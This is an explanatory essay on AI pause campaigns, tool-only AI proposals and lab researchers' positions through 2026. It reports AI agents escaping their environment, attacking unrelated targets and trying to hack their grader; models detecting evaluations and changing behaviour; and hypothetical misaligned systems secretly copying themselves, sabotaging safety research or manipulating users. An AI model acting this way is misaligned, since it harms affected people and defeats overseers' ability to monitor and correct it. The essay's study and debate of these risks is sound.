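Da Rui and Fournes explain PauseAI's strategy with an imaginary meeting in which an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament on the risk of catastrophe. The member more or less believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would hurt her politically and her voters have never mentioned the subject. They say something similar happened at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

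Advocates of a pause think an international pause requires a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a treaty framework ready to use, and the ability to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI works on the public mandate, the political will and the ability to respond to sudden events. It leaves most of the work of persuading elites and drafting the treaty framework to credible experts and policy organisations such as ControlAI and MIRI. Its volunteers start local groups, train other organisers, hold protests and email their representatives. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also suggests a possible shortcut through the supply chain. Nearly all the chips used to train AI depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, so a pause by any one of these companies would stop the rest of the industry.

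A movement of this kind needs one demand, even though its leaders would accept several policies. Fournes says calling for a pause is a means to the movement's real goal, a large body of citizens who understand catastrophic risk. These citizens could also support red lines, an international agency or the capacity to pause later. He thinks a precise demand makes it harder for politicians to turn the movement to other purposes.

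ControlAI focuses mainly on lawmakers, but it also recruits the public, and Fournes has called this public work "shallower" than PauseAI's. A commenter had asked why ControlAI's newsletter and the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement attracted so much more support than PauseAI did. Fournes replied that a signature or subscription is only surface-level support, whereas PauseAI tries to create supporters who take on the issue as their own and persuade the people around them. He meant the word as a description, not an insult, and called the groups complementary. His criticism does not really apply to ControlAI's briefings, which are meant to change the minds of a few people with power.

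Money explains part of the difference in reach. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, while Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at about ten times his own group's. But there is evidence that governments can act without a mass movement. The same commenter pointed to a US government ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible public campaign had demanded. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure. He now claims only that a lasting international pause needs organised support, because one leader can cancel another's order overnight.

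PauseAI still has little evidence that its method works. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who joined a London march in February 2026 because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A participant replied that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that nobody seemed to change their mind. PauseAI is also weak in the two countries where companies build most frontier AI, the United States and China. It has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate body. According to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, the two have broken with each other.

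### If no warning disaster comes

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause will almost certainly need a triggering event. Sceptics object that if AI is misaligned, there may be no event dramatic enough. A capable system that wanted power would have little reason to alert everyone by killing people early. It would do better to secretly run copies of itself inside the company that built it, sabotage safety research and take control of the company's computers. The most alarming thing the public ever heard might be that a company had caught its model trying to escape. On this view, PauseAI's plan works only if alignment is hard and the AI also gives itself away in time, and the sceptics doubt that both will be true.

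PauseAI replies that a movement has to exist before the opportunity does, and that the opportunity need not be a disaster. Da Rui and Fournes had already tried out a rapid-response system when Anthropic released its Mythos model. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British organisers expected AI progress to be their main source of new members.

Events in September 2026 gave advocates of a pause some support. Jacob Coxon resigned and told the public that AI researchers seriously believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while newspapers were reporting that rogue AI agents had hacked companies. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Foot (2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Two people had attended its first protest three years earlier. Fournes urged everyone in AI safety to drop their other work and contact journalists and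 politicians, because he thought the opportunity might last only days.

So people can become alarmed without a mass-casualty disaster, and news of misbehaving agents, which the sceptics expected to have little effect, seems to have helped. Turning that alarm into policy is harder. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at PauseAI's rally on 21 November at around 1,000. That is over three times the 300 who marched in London in February, but far fewer than had signed up, and no pause treaty had followed by early December. The episode also doesn't answer the sceptics' worst case, in which the dangerous system hides successfully. MIRI says there is no guarantee of a warning before a catastrophe, so it thinks countries might have to use the off switch without one.

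### How far the two sides agree

In practice, pause groups and tool campaigners often work together. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and works closely with ControlAI there. Both camps want to prevent superintelligence through an international agreement with inspectors and controls on computing power, and neither would restrict an AI that reads cancer scans.

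Aguirre and PauseAI disagree about whether to allow the next general model. Suppose a developer wants to train one with 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a tenth of Aguirre's cap, so he would consider licensing it if the developer made a good enough safety case. But it is ten times PauseAI's limit, so PauseAI would refuse permission until someone could guarantee that the model was safe, even if no one ever could.

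## Why some lab researchers and their allies will not back a ban

Tool campaigners and pause groups disagree about the next training run, but both want governments to impose some kind of ban. Many safety researchers at frontier developers share their fear of catastrophe but will not join them. These researchers think a worldwide ban is unlikely, so someone has to prepare for a world in which companies keep racing. They also think that a careful company that stops alone would only lose its lead, and that a ban nobody can define would be bad law.

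### Why a worried company keeps building

Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to companies that care less about safety.

Part of the bet is that a leading company can change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

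A company that stopped by itself would lose its influence, its customers and probably many of its researchers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

This argument applies to stopping alone, not to a treaty that stops everyone, which is what PauseAI demands. Amodei gives further reasons for rejecting a general halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building if it ever stopped believing that. The first reason mostly fails if the ban also binds China. The tool campaigners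 deny the third, so much of the dispute about bans is about how hard AI is to control.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025, as the Future of Life Institute launched its superintelligence statement, Max Tegmark published a post that sorted the AI safety community into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply published within days, quotes his definitions. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their company or country should build it first. People in Camp B think nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

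Tegmark's evidence was that both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but when he offered the 2025 statement to the chief executive of every US frontier developer, none signed. He also thought that Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have approved them.

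Several readers objected that Tegmark had left them out. One was annoyed that he and others did not seem to understand a third position of trying hard for global coordination, also investing in safety in case the race continues, and not expecting a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Someone can hold this position without caring which company wins. Other readers worried that asking people to choose a side would make them defend it. A supporter replied that the split already existed, and that an alliance including both people trying to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it had only hidden the conflict.

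An OpenAI researcher gave the most detailed reasons for not signing the statement. The researcher found it vague and hard to put into practice, and expected laws based on it to have bad results. People don't agree on what superintelligence is, or on what would count as working on it rather than on AI in general. A prohibition would probably drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, and the researcher thought transparency was essential to making AI go well.

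Tegmark had anticipated the complaint about definitions. He argued that experts should write the legal wording after the political will exists. He compared this to laws against child pornography, where he said people agreed on the need for a ban before lawmakers defined "child" and "pornography". Another signatory pointed out that an agreement need not begin with law, since biologists observed a moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments in 1975 without a law requiring it.

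The comparison with child pornography is only partly convincing. Lawmakers defining child pornography were arguing about borderline cases of something that already existed and that nearly everyone could recognise. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and people who want to ban it disagree about whether the next large training run might produce one. A person asked to sign can't tell whether the eventual law would stop work in 2027 or 2040. That is a reason to ask for a clearer proposal, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Both Aguirre and PauseAI had already published numerical limits that a court could apply.

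Better wording would not solve a ban's secrecy problem, which depends on whether inspectors could find hidden projects. But secrecy is also a risk without a ban, because companies in a race have their own reasons to conceal what their best models can do.

Other reluctant readers agreed with part of the statement. One would have signed if it had asked only for scientific consensus on safety, but objected to also requiring strong public buy-in. This reader doubted that polls or votes were a good way to make critical decisions, and gave free speech, immigration and free markets as examples of good things that the public often instinctively dislikes. Another, who leaned towards Camp A, complained that advocates of a ban rarely explain how their treaty would work in current politics, with Russia at war and China threatening Taiwan. This reader would have taken them more seriously if they had proposed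 something on the scale of past nuclear agreements, such as New START or the deal with Iran.

The OpenAI researcher also assured colleagues that signing would not hurt their careers. Tegmark had reported that someone at a leading company wanted to sign but was afraid to. Both accounts could be true, since people can fear a punishment that would never come. The assurance looks less reliable after October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The firings were not about signing a statement, and by their count 394 OpenAI employees had signed a different statement that summer.

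### Whether the two plans compete

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, written by someone pessimistic about alignment, says Tegmark's question would push people further apart and proposes sorting plans instead of people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later, from a better position. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can work on one and still hope the other succeeds.

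Two honest people might choose differently between pushing for a halt and working on safety because they disagree about how likely an AI race is to go well. Let *q* be the chance of a worldwide halt, *b* the chance that things go well with a halt, and *r* the chance that they go well in a race. The overall chance of a good outcome is *qb* + (1 − *q*)*r*. Raising *q* by one percentage point adds *b* − *r* points, while raising *r* by one point adds 1 − *q*. Suppose *q* is 10% and *b* is 90%. For someone who thinks a race has an 80% chance of going well, raising *r* by a point through safety work adds nine times as much as raising *q* by a point. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, the two gains are almost equal.

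The post goes further, arguing that Plan 2 receives so much more money that even people who place more hope in it should often support Plan 1. It gives no figures, but Douglas (2026) provides some evidence in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, and he says it has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. One of its largest grants went to OpenAI in exchange for a board seat.

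The imbalance is probably real, but whether it is big enough to justify switching depends on the donor's forecast. The optimist in the example should switch only if the next dollar raises the chance of a halt more than nine times as much as it improves the odds in a race. That could be true of a neglected cause, but some causes stay neglected because nobody can make progress on them. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than funding a campaign, though, and the writer's main complaint was that people who thought a coordinated halt would be good still would not say so in public.

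Some readers gave reasons a halt might be bad. A long one might become unstable, or create a bureaucracy that stifles innovation and makes sensible AI policy harder. Governments might also refuse to stop until they had seen a frightening model. In that case, a careful developer might do better to build one first, show it to world leaders, and then use its lead to work on safety.

The plans do conflict over that last strategy. A researcher can study alignment without making a treaty any harder, but a company that stays at the frontier to have influence gives its competitors a reason to go faster. One reader made this point about Plan 2 in general, arguing that people who think they are the safest developers will want to get ahead.

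### An older argument for pausing later

The idea of waiting for stronger models before pausing dates back to at least September 2023. In an online debate that month, an anonymous researcher at an AI lab argued that a pause should start only when a model reached a measured level of danger. For example, testers could check whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. If it completed 80% of the steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that it would not cause the harm in question.

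The researcher preferred a later pause to an immediate one because safety researchers would have more powerful models to study during it. The researcher also expected support to grow as the evidence became clearer, so a later pause might last longer, and thought it would be easier to enact because nobody would have to give up something they were already doing. However, an immediate pause is harder for companies to game and simpler to explain, which matters a great deal when the public will hear only about five words.

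This argument depended largely on feasibility. The researcher tentatively thought the best outcome might be a permanent worldwide halt combined with one tightly monitored government project, but set that aside as unrealistic. That ideal is close to MIRI's, though the post's practical advice is almost the opposite.

The post also warned against building public pressure. Companies that want to look safe may do work that impresses the public instead of work that helps, and the most useful alignment research is technical and hard to explain. At the extreme, compliance and publicity departments could replace safety teams. The researcher said this was already happening a little, since labs were choosing their public statements partly with people worried about extinction in mind. The post conceded that public pressure has the huge advantage of getting more done.

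The post was written when GPT-4 was the leading model and tests for dangerous abilities were new. Three years later, something like the trigger it described has occurred, but the law was not in place. In August 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI chose what to pause and when to resume, and its rivals did not pause.

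### From the July letter to Amodei's plans

By then opinion inside the companies had shifted. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Its signatories say that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

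The letter had 1,171 signatures in an early count and 1,324 in a later one that Willison quotes. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Many who would not endorse a ban on superintelligence could endorse the letter because it commits nobody to slowing down. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for mechanisms to use later and does not call for a change of pace now. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague", perhaps because Washington had just forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

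Over the next two months, people became less careful about what they said publicly. After the Hugging Face attack, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

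Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown agents acting as a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

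His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law forbids such agreements. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

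Amodei also explains why he did not want to slow down in 2023. Models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models' alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models offer plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. The anonymous researcher makes the same case for pausing later, but Amodei still does not propose a pause. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

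At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

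Amodei asked for more than that on 30 November. His second essay outlines a law requiring developers to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that finished a much more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer.

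ControlAI's rule would forbid AIs from improving other AIs, which Amodei's speed limit would only delay. The power to block training runs might matter more. Frequent use of that power could result in something close to the conditional pause of 2023, while companies would be free to continue if the government never used it.

### What the plans would slow down

Anthropic took two voluntary steps along with the essay. It will try a 14-day waiting period, and it delayed a large training run by six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

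Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, then in the group's model it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

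These are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last one is a little too low. Even if the true delays were twice as long, they would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The agency would have to make up most of the difference by using its power to lengthen the wait.

Lifland supports most of the proposed law but would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks a domestic law cannot be enough because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts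 without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Some campaigners had already objected in June that Anthropic and OpenAI talked about the option to slow down while building the self-improving systems they warned about. They advised people not to treat vague statements as victories. One reader replied that wanting the option is a clear position in itself. Someone who expects AI to go well with reasonable precautions can regard the ability to pause later as one of those precautions, and still think that pausing now would throw away enormous benefits. This is a fair defence of someone with that forecast, but it is harder to apply to a company whose chief executive says the pace is already too fast.

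### Whether worried staff should leave

If the companies won't stop, their employees still have to decide whether to help them. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't bear to think his life's work might do harm, and he asks lab staff whether they are doing the same. He thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with their employer's main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

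Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and concedes that they have real reasons, above all that they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. Tomek Korbak, one of those OpenAI fired, had investigated why it was becoming harder to monitor the written reasoning of the company's newest models. He was also the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. An outsider could hardly have done the first job, but OpenAI was able to end his access in a day.

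The effect of leaving a lab also depends on the researcher's job. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Coxon says he had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. His departure slightly reduced Anthropic's capability research. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may build the same model with less scrutiny, though this harm could be offset if the departure changes opinion elsewhere or the researcher does more useful work outside.

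In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he is joining METR, an outside evaluator. He argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. If companies give evaluators the access that Amodei promises, people like Benton could keep much of the insider's advantage without working for the company they are checking. Researchers who leave could also join LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and he tells readers that his letter is also meant to recruit.

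### Money, status and sincere disagreement

Critics often suspect that lab employees reject a ban because it would cost them money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this charge against Anthropic as a company. He allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public, and has described a potential market of $30 trillion. He doesn't want such a company to set the rules for its own industry. Amodei's September essay gives Karpf's argument some support. In it, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader.

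*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives good evidence against a cruder version of the charge, that companies invented the danger to make their products sound impressive or to get rid of small competitors. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Several company leaders were also giving the same warnings before they had companies. This shows that the fear is sincere and widely shared, but money may still affect which remedy people prefer. Someone who honestly fears extinction can still find it convenient to believe that a ban is impossible.

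*Plan 1 and Plan 2* attributes reluctance to support a halt more to status than to money. It argues that some people want to be the ones who build superintelligence and persuade themselves that they would do it most safely, and that sincere researchers who work alongside them gradually absorb their reluctance. One commenter listed ten possible biases, including the wish for wealth and the fear of seeming weird to friends, and guessed that wanting to feel important and in control mattered more than wanting to be rich.

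Douglas describes how this could happen without anyone being dishonest. Young researchers want mentors at frontier labs, and he has heard that some apply to safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a lab. This makes them careful about criticising companies that might hire them. He expects this caution to grow as Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation fund more of the field. His evidence is mostly personal observation, but the incentives he describes are easy to check, and they all discourage criticism of the labs.

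The best evidence that the disagreement is sincere comes from the commenter who listed the biases. This commenter walked some lab-friendly researchers through the whole argument that alignment is hard and made sure they understood each step, but they still rejected particular steps. Some didn't think AI would improve itself suddenly enough to make the next training run the last. Others thought developers could keep a model correctable by people as long as they didn't push its abilities too far. The commenter favours international coordination, but was less than 75% confident of the pessimistic answer on any of these points. Another reader was unimpressed and said experts who claim safe AGI is achievable should defend that claim in public against serious criticism.

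Lab staff's beliefs are hard to use as evidence because of who chooses to work at the labs. People who think the race will kill everyone mostly don't take jobs in it, and some who change their minds leave, as Coxon and Benton did. Those who remain will be more optimistic on average, even if their salaries haven't influenced their opinions, so their pessimism is more telling than their optimism. In *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) summarises an Axios report from 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release. Some want to keep future models inside the company, which would protect the public from misuse but add to the secrecy that the OpenAI researcher had feared from a ban. Others are asking whether to train new models at all.

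## Whether tools can be told apart from agents and stay useful

A tool-only restriction needs a test that separates tools from agents, and tools useful enough that people will accept giving up agents. Yudkowsky and Gwern doubted that tools could be both safe and competitive, years before anyone proposed the restriction. They wrote before language models could do much useful work, and later events have supported some of their arguments and weakened others.

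### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky had imagined a far more powerful Google Maps, which would find the best plan, display it and leave a person to carry it out. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that making such a planner safe would take much the same skills and research as making a safe agent, because a useful planner would already contain most of the dangerous parts. He did not say that such a planner was impossible or even a bad idea.

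One of those parts is the search for plans. Karnofsky's outline had the program score every possible action, but Google Maps doesn't even score every possible route, and a problem like curing a disease has far too many possible actions to list. Yudkowsky compared this to Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 30 years, new mathematics and new software to find a program that solves the cube from any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid human experts would also have to do original research and write its own code. The user would see only the recommendation, not the extensive independent work behind it.

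Explaining the plan is also hard. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, a doctor can't confirm this by reading an explanation. Programmers could make the planner prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be selecting its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a forum user, a patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner tells the patient that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

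*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planner's best plan will often involve the planner itself. Its owner wants to use the available money, energy and influence as effectively as possible, and a very intelligent machine may be the most effective resource the owner has. The owner can refuse to give the machine more control, but an owner who has learned to trust its advice will have little reason to refuse.

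Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers had repeatedly coped with problems like these. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a guide. He argued that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, would be much harder to explain because it blended 107 algorithms. He has turned out to be closer to the truth on this point. Developers train today's leading models instead of writing them line by line, and they can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer.

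### Gwern's argument about competition

Gwern argued in 2016 that people would abandon even a perfectly safe tool because agents are worth more to them. For example, a driver would rather be taken to the destination than be given good directions.

A person who must approve every step also limits the speed of the whole process. If approvals take up a share *h* of the total time, a faster machine can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a trader accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed. Human involvement can also introduce errors. In chess contests that allowed players to consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, victories increasingly came from an opponent's human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

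Gwern also claimed that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games it had studied. An agent can also do anything a tool can, simply by taking no action, so in principle it never has to be worse.

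This second argument proves less than it seems to, because many of Gwern's examples are actions inside a computer that a tool-only restriction could allow, such as choosing which images to train on or how long to work on a problem. A reader who worked in high-frequency trading objected that these are very far from full autonomy and don't seem dangerous. Another critic thought most of a model's intelligence came from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and that an agent was a fairly thin layer on top.

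Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes how companies now train models in two stages. A model first learns to imitate human writing, then learns by trial and error to reason before answering, to act through software, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. A regulator who banned trial-and-error training would stop companies from training agents in this way, but would also ban the models that are best at answering questions.

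*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online page supporting Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be effective tends to make it more driven, even if its engineers want it to be docile.

If Gwern is right about demand, good tools could make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that whoever builds powerful agents will be able to plug in the excellent planners that tool makers have developed. It considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, the opposite of what the tool campaigners want, so that the first influential agents are weak. Agents are already in wide use, so the warning now applies mainly to a ban on agents that holds for some years and then fails.

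### Tegmark's definition and Worley's objection

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defined a tool as AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals. He counted self-driving cars, the AI that had just earned its developers a Nobel Prize, and military systems then in use. He did not count AGI, because nobody knew how to control it, but he said it could become a tool if a developer worked out how to control it and proved that the method worked.

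Gordon Worley, a reader who agreed with Tegmark about the race, asked him about the long-standing arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds, because a tool can acquire the same drive for power and people can do great harm with a tool they fully control. Tegmark answered that he had defined tool AI as controllable. An AI without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standard, so its developer could not release it. He compared controllable but dangerous tools to plastic explosives, where the law already limits who may use them and how.

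This answers Worley's question. If nobody can guarantee control of a planner like the one Yudkowsky described, it isn't a tool and companies aren't allowed to sell it. But this moves the whole difficulty into the safety standard, which somebody still has to write.

Tegmark wanted a standard like those for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. Testing alone can establish such a rate with 95% confidence after about three million hours without a failure. Ten thousand copies of an AI agent would complete those hours in under two weeks, so the amount of testing is no great obstacle. However, the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way after the test. A jet engine can't detect that it is being tested, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they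 are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Three million hours of bookkeeping would also reveal little about how an agent would behave when it first had the chance to take something valuable.

Worley was not satisfied. He wrote that most people think of a hammer when they hear "tool", but that Tegmark's definition would include an agent that operated independently as long as people could somehow control it. He thought the term was a new name for what the field already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, and that the advice amounted to "build AI safely".

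He is right that the definition does not describe any particular kind of machine, but it would still have an effect as law. Drug laws don't define a good drug either, but they make a company prove its case before it sells anything. What Tegmark's rule would permit depends on the failure rate it demands and the evidence it accepts. A strict version might remove every general agent now on the market, while a lenient one would change almost nothing, and people could call both a tool-only policy.

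### One language model and three tests

Suppose a programmer asks a general language model why a shop's payment page keeps crashing. The model replies with a likely cause and a few lines of code, which the programmer reads and pastes in. Karnofsky would have recognised the model as a tool, since it only works out a fix and leaves the programmer to apply it.

The programmer then writes a short program that runs the model's code, returns the result to the model as its next question, and repeats this until the model reports that the page works. The model is the same, but the whole system now pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. One observer recalled that within a few weeks of OpenAI opening access to its model in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from executing,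 but it takes very little work to join them again.

The table shows how three possible tests would judge the same model as the programmer gives it more freedom.

| How the programmer uses the model | Narrow domain | No autonomous action | Proven controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers questions | Fails, because the model is general | Passes | Needs proof about the answers |
| It runs code after a person approves each command | Fails | Borderline | Needs proof that the approvals work |
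| It runs code unsupervised | Fails | Fails | Needs proof about the whole system |

The narrowness test gives the same result in every row, so it doesn't detect the change from tool to agent. Judging the job instead of the model wouldn't help, because all three failures would become passes. A developer could try to make the model narrow by training it only on software. The model then couldn't give legal advice, but a machine that understands software very well could also be good at breaking into computers. Narrowness works better for systems like AlphaFold, whose only output is the shape of a protein.

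A ban on autonomous action would cover a model that acts in a loop, but autonomy comes in degrees. A programmer might approve every command, approve one in a hundred, or let the system read files freely and ask only before changing one. People also approve actions without checking them. Gwern notes that Google Maps only recommends routes, yet so many drivers follow them that the recommendations change a city's traffic.

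If a company sells a model that only produces text, and a customer turns it into an agent in an afternoon, it is also unclear which of them has broken a rule that keeps AI to tools. The law could instead forbid companies to train models to work as agents. This would make the agents worse, but it might not get rid of them. Gwern observed that even GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could imitate an agent, because people with goals had written the text.

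Proven controllability is the only one of the three tests that applies to the model, the loop and the code runner together. A developer might show that the code runner can't reach the internet, the agent can edit only the payment page, and a person can stop it at any moment. This agent could pass, while a chatbot that nobody can stop from giving dangerous advice could fail. This seems the most sensible result, but the regulator would no longer be separating tools from agents.

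A workable rule would probably use all three. Narrow systems could pass with little scrutiny, and systems with more freedom to act could require more proof. Aguirre's scheme for autonomy, generality and intelligence has roughly this structure. This approach still depends on someone being able to supply that proof for a general agent, which is the hardest case.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

With Scientist AI, Bengio is trying to make that proof easier by building a very capable system with no goals. LawZero, his nonprofit, says agency depends on a system's means of acting on the world, its goal-directedness and its intelligence, all of which come in degrees. Its researchers want to limit the first two and increase the third. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as a bet that an AI's growing ability can go into explaining the world instead of open-ended action.

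The central component is the Predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training would differ from a chatbot's because its developers would first label most text as something that somebody said. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's announcement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, while whether the product is safe remains a separate question. The Predictor should therefore learn to explain why people say things without copying their aims.

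The training must also not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. A system that forecasts bank failures and earns a reward whenever a forecast comes true could learn to issue alarming forecasts, because frightened customers would withdraw their money and cause the failures. The Predictor would never get such a reward. It would learn from a fixed dataset, and later events could enter only as ordinary records in the data for a future version.

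A separate program, which people can inspect, would take any actions needed. If it proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences. A guardrail would block the patch if installing it raised the estimated odds of a specified harm too much compared with doing nothing.

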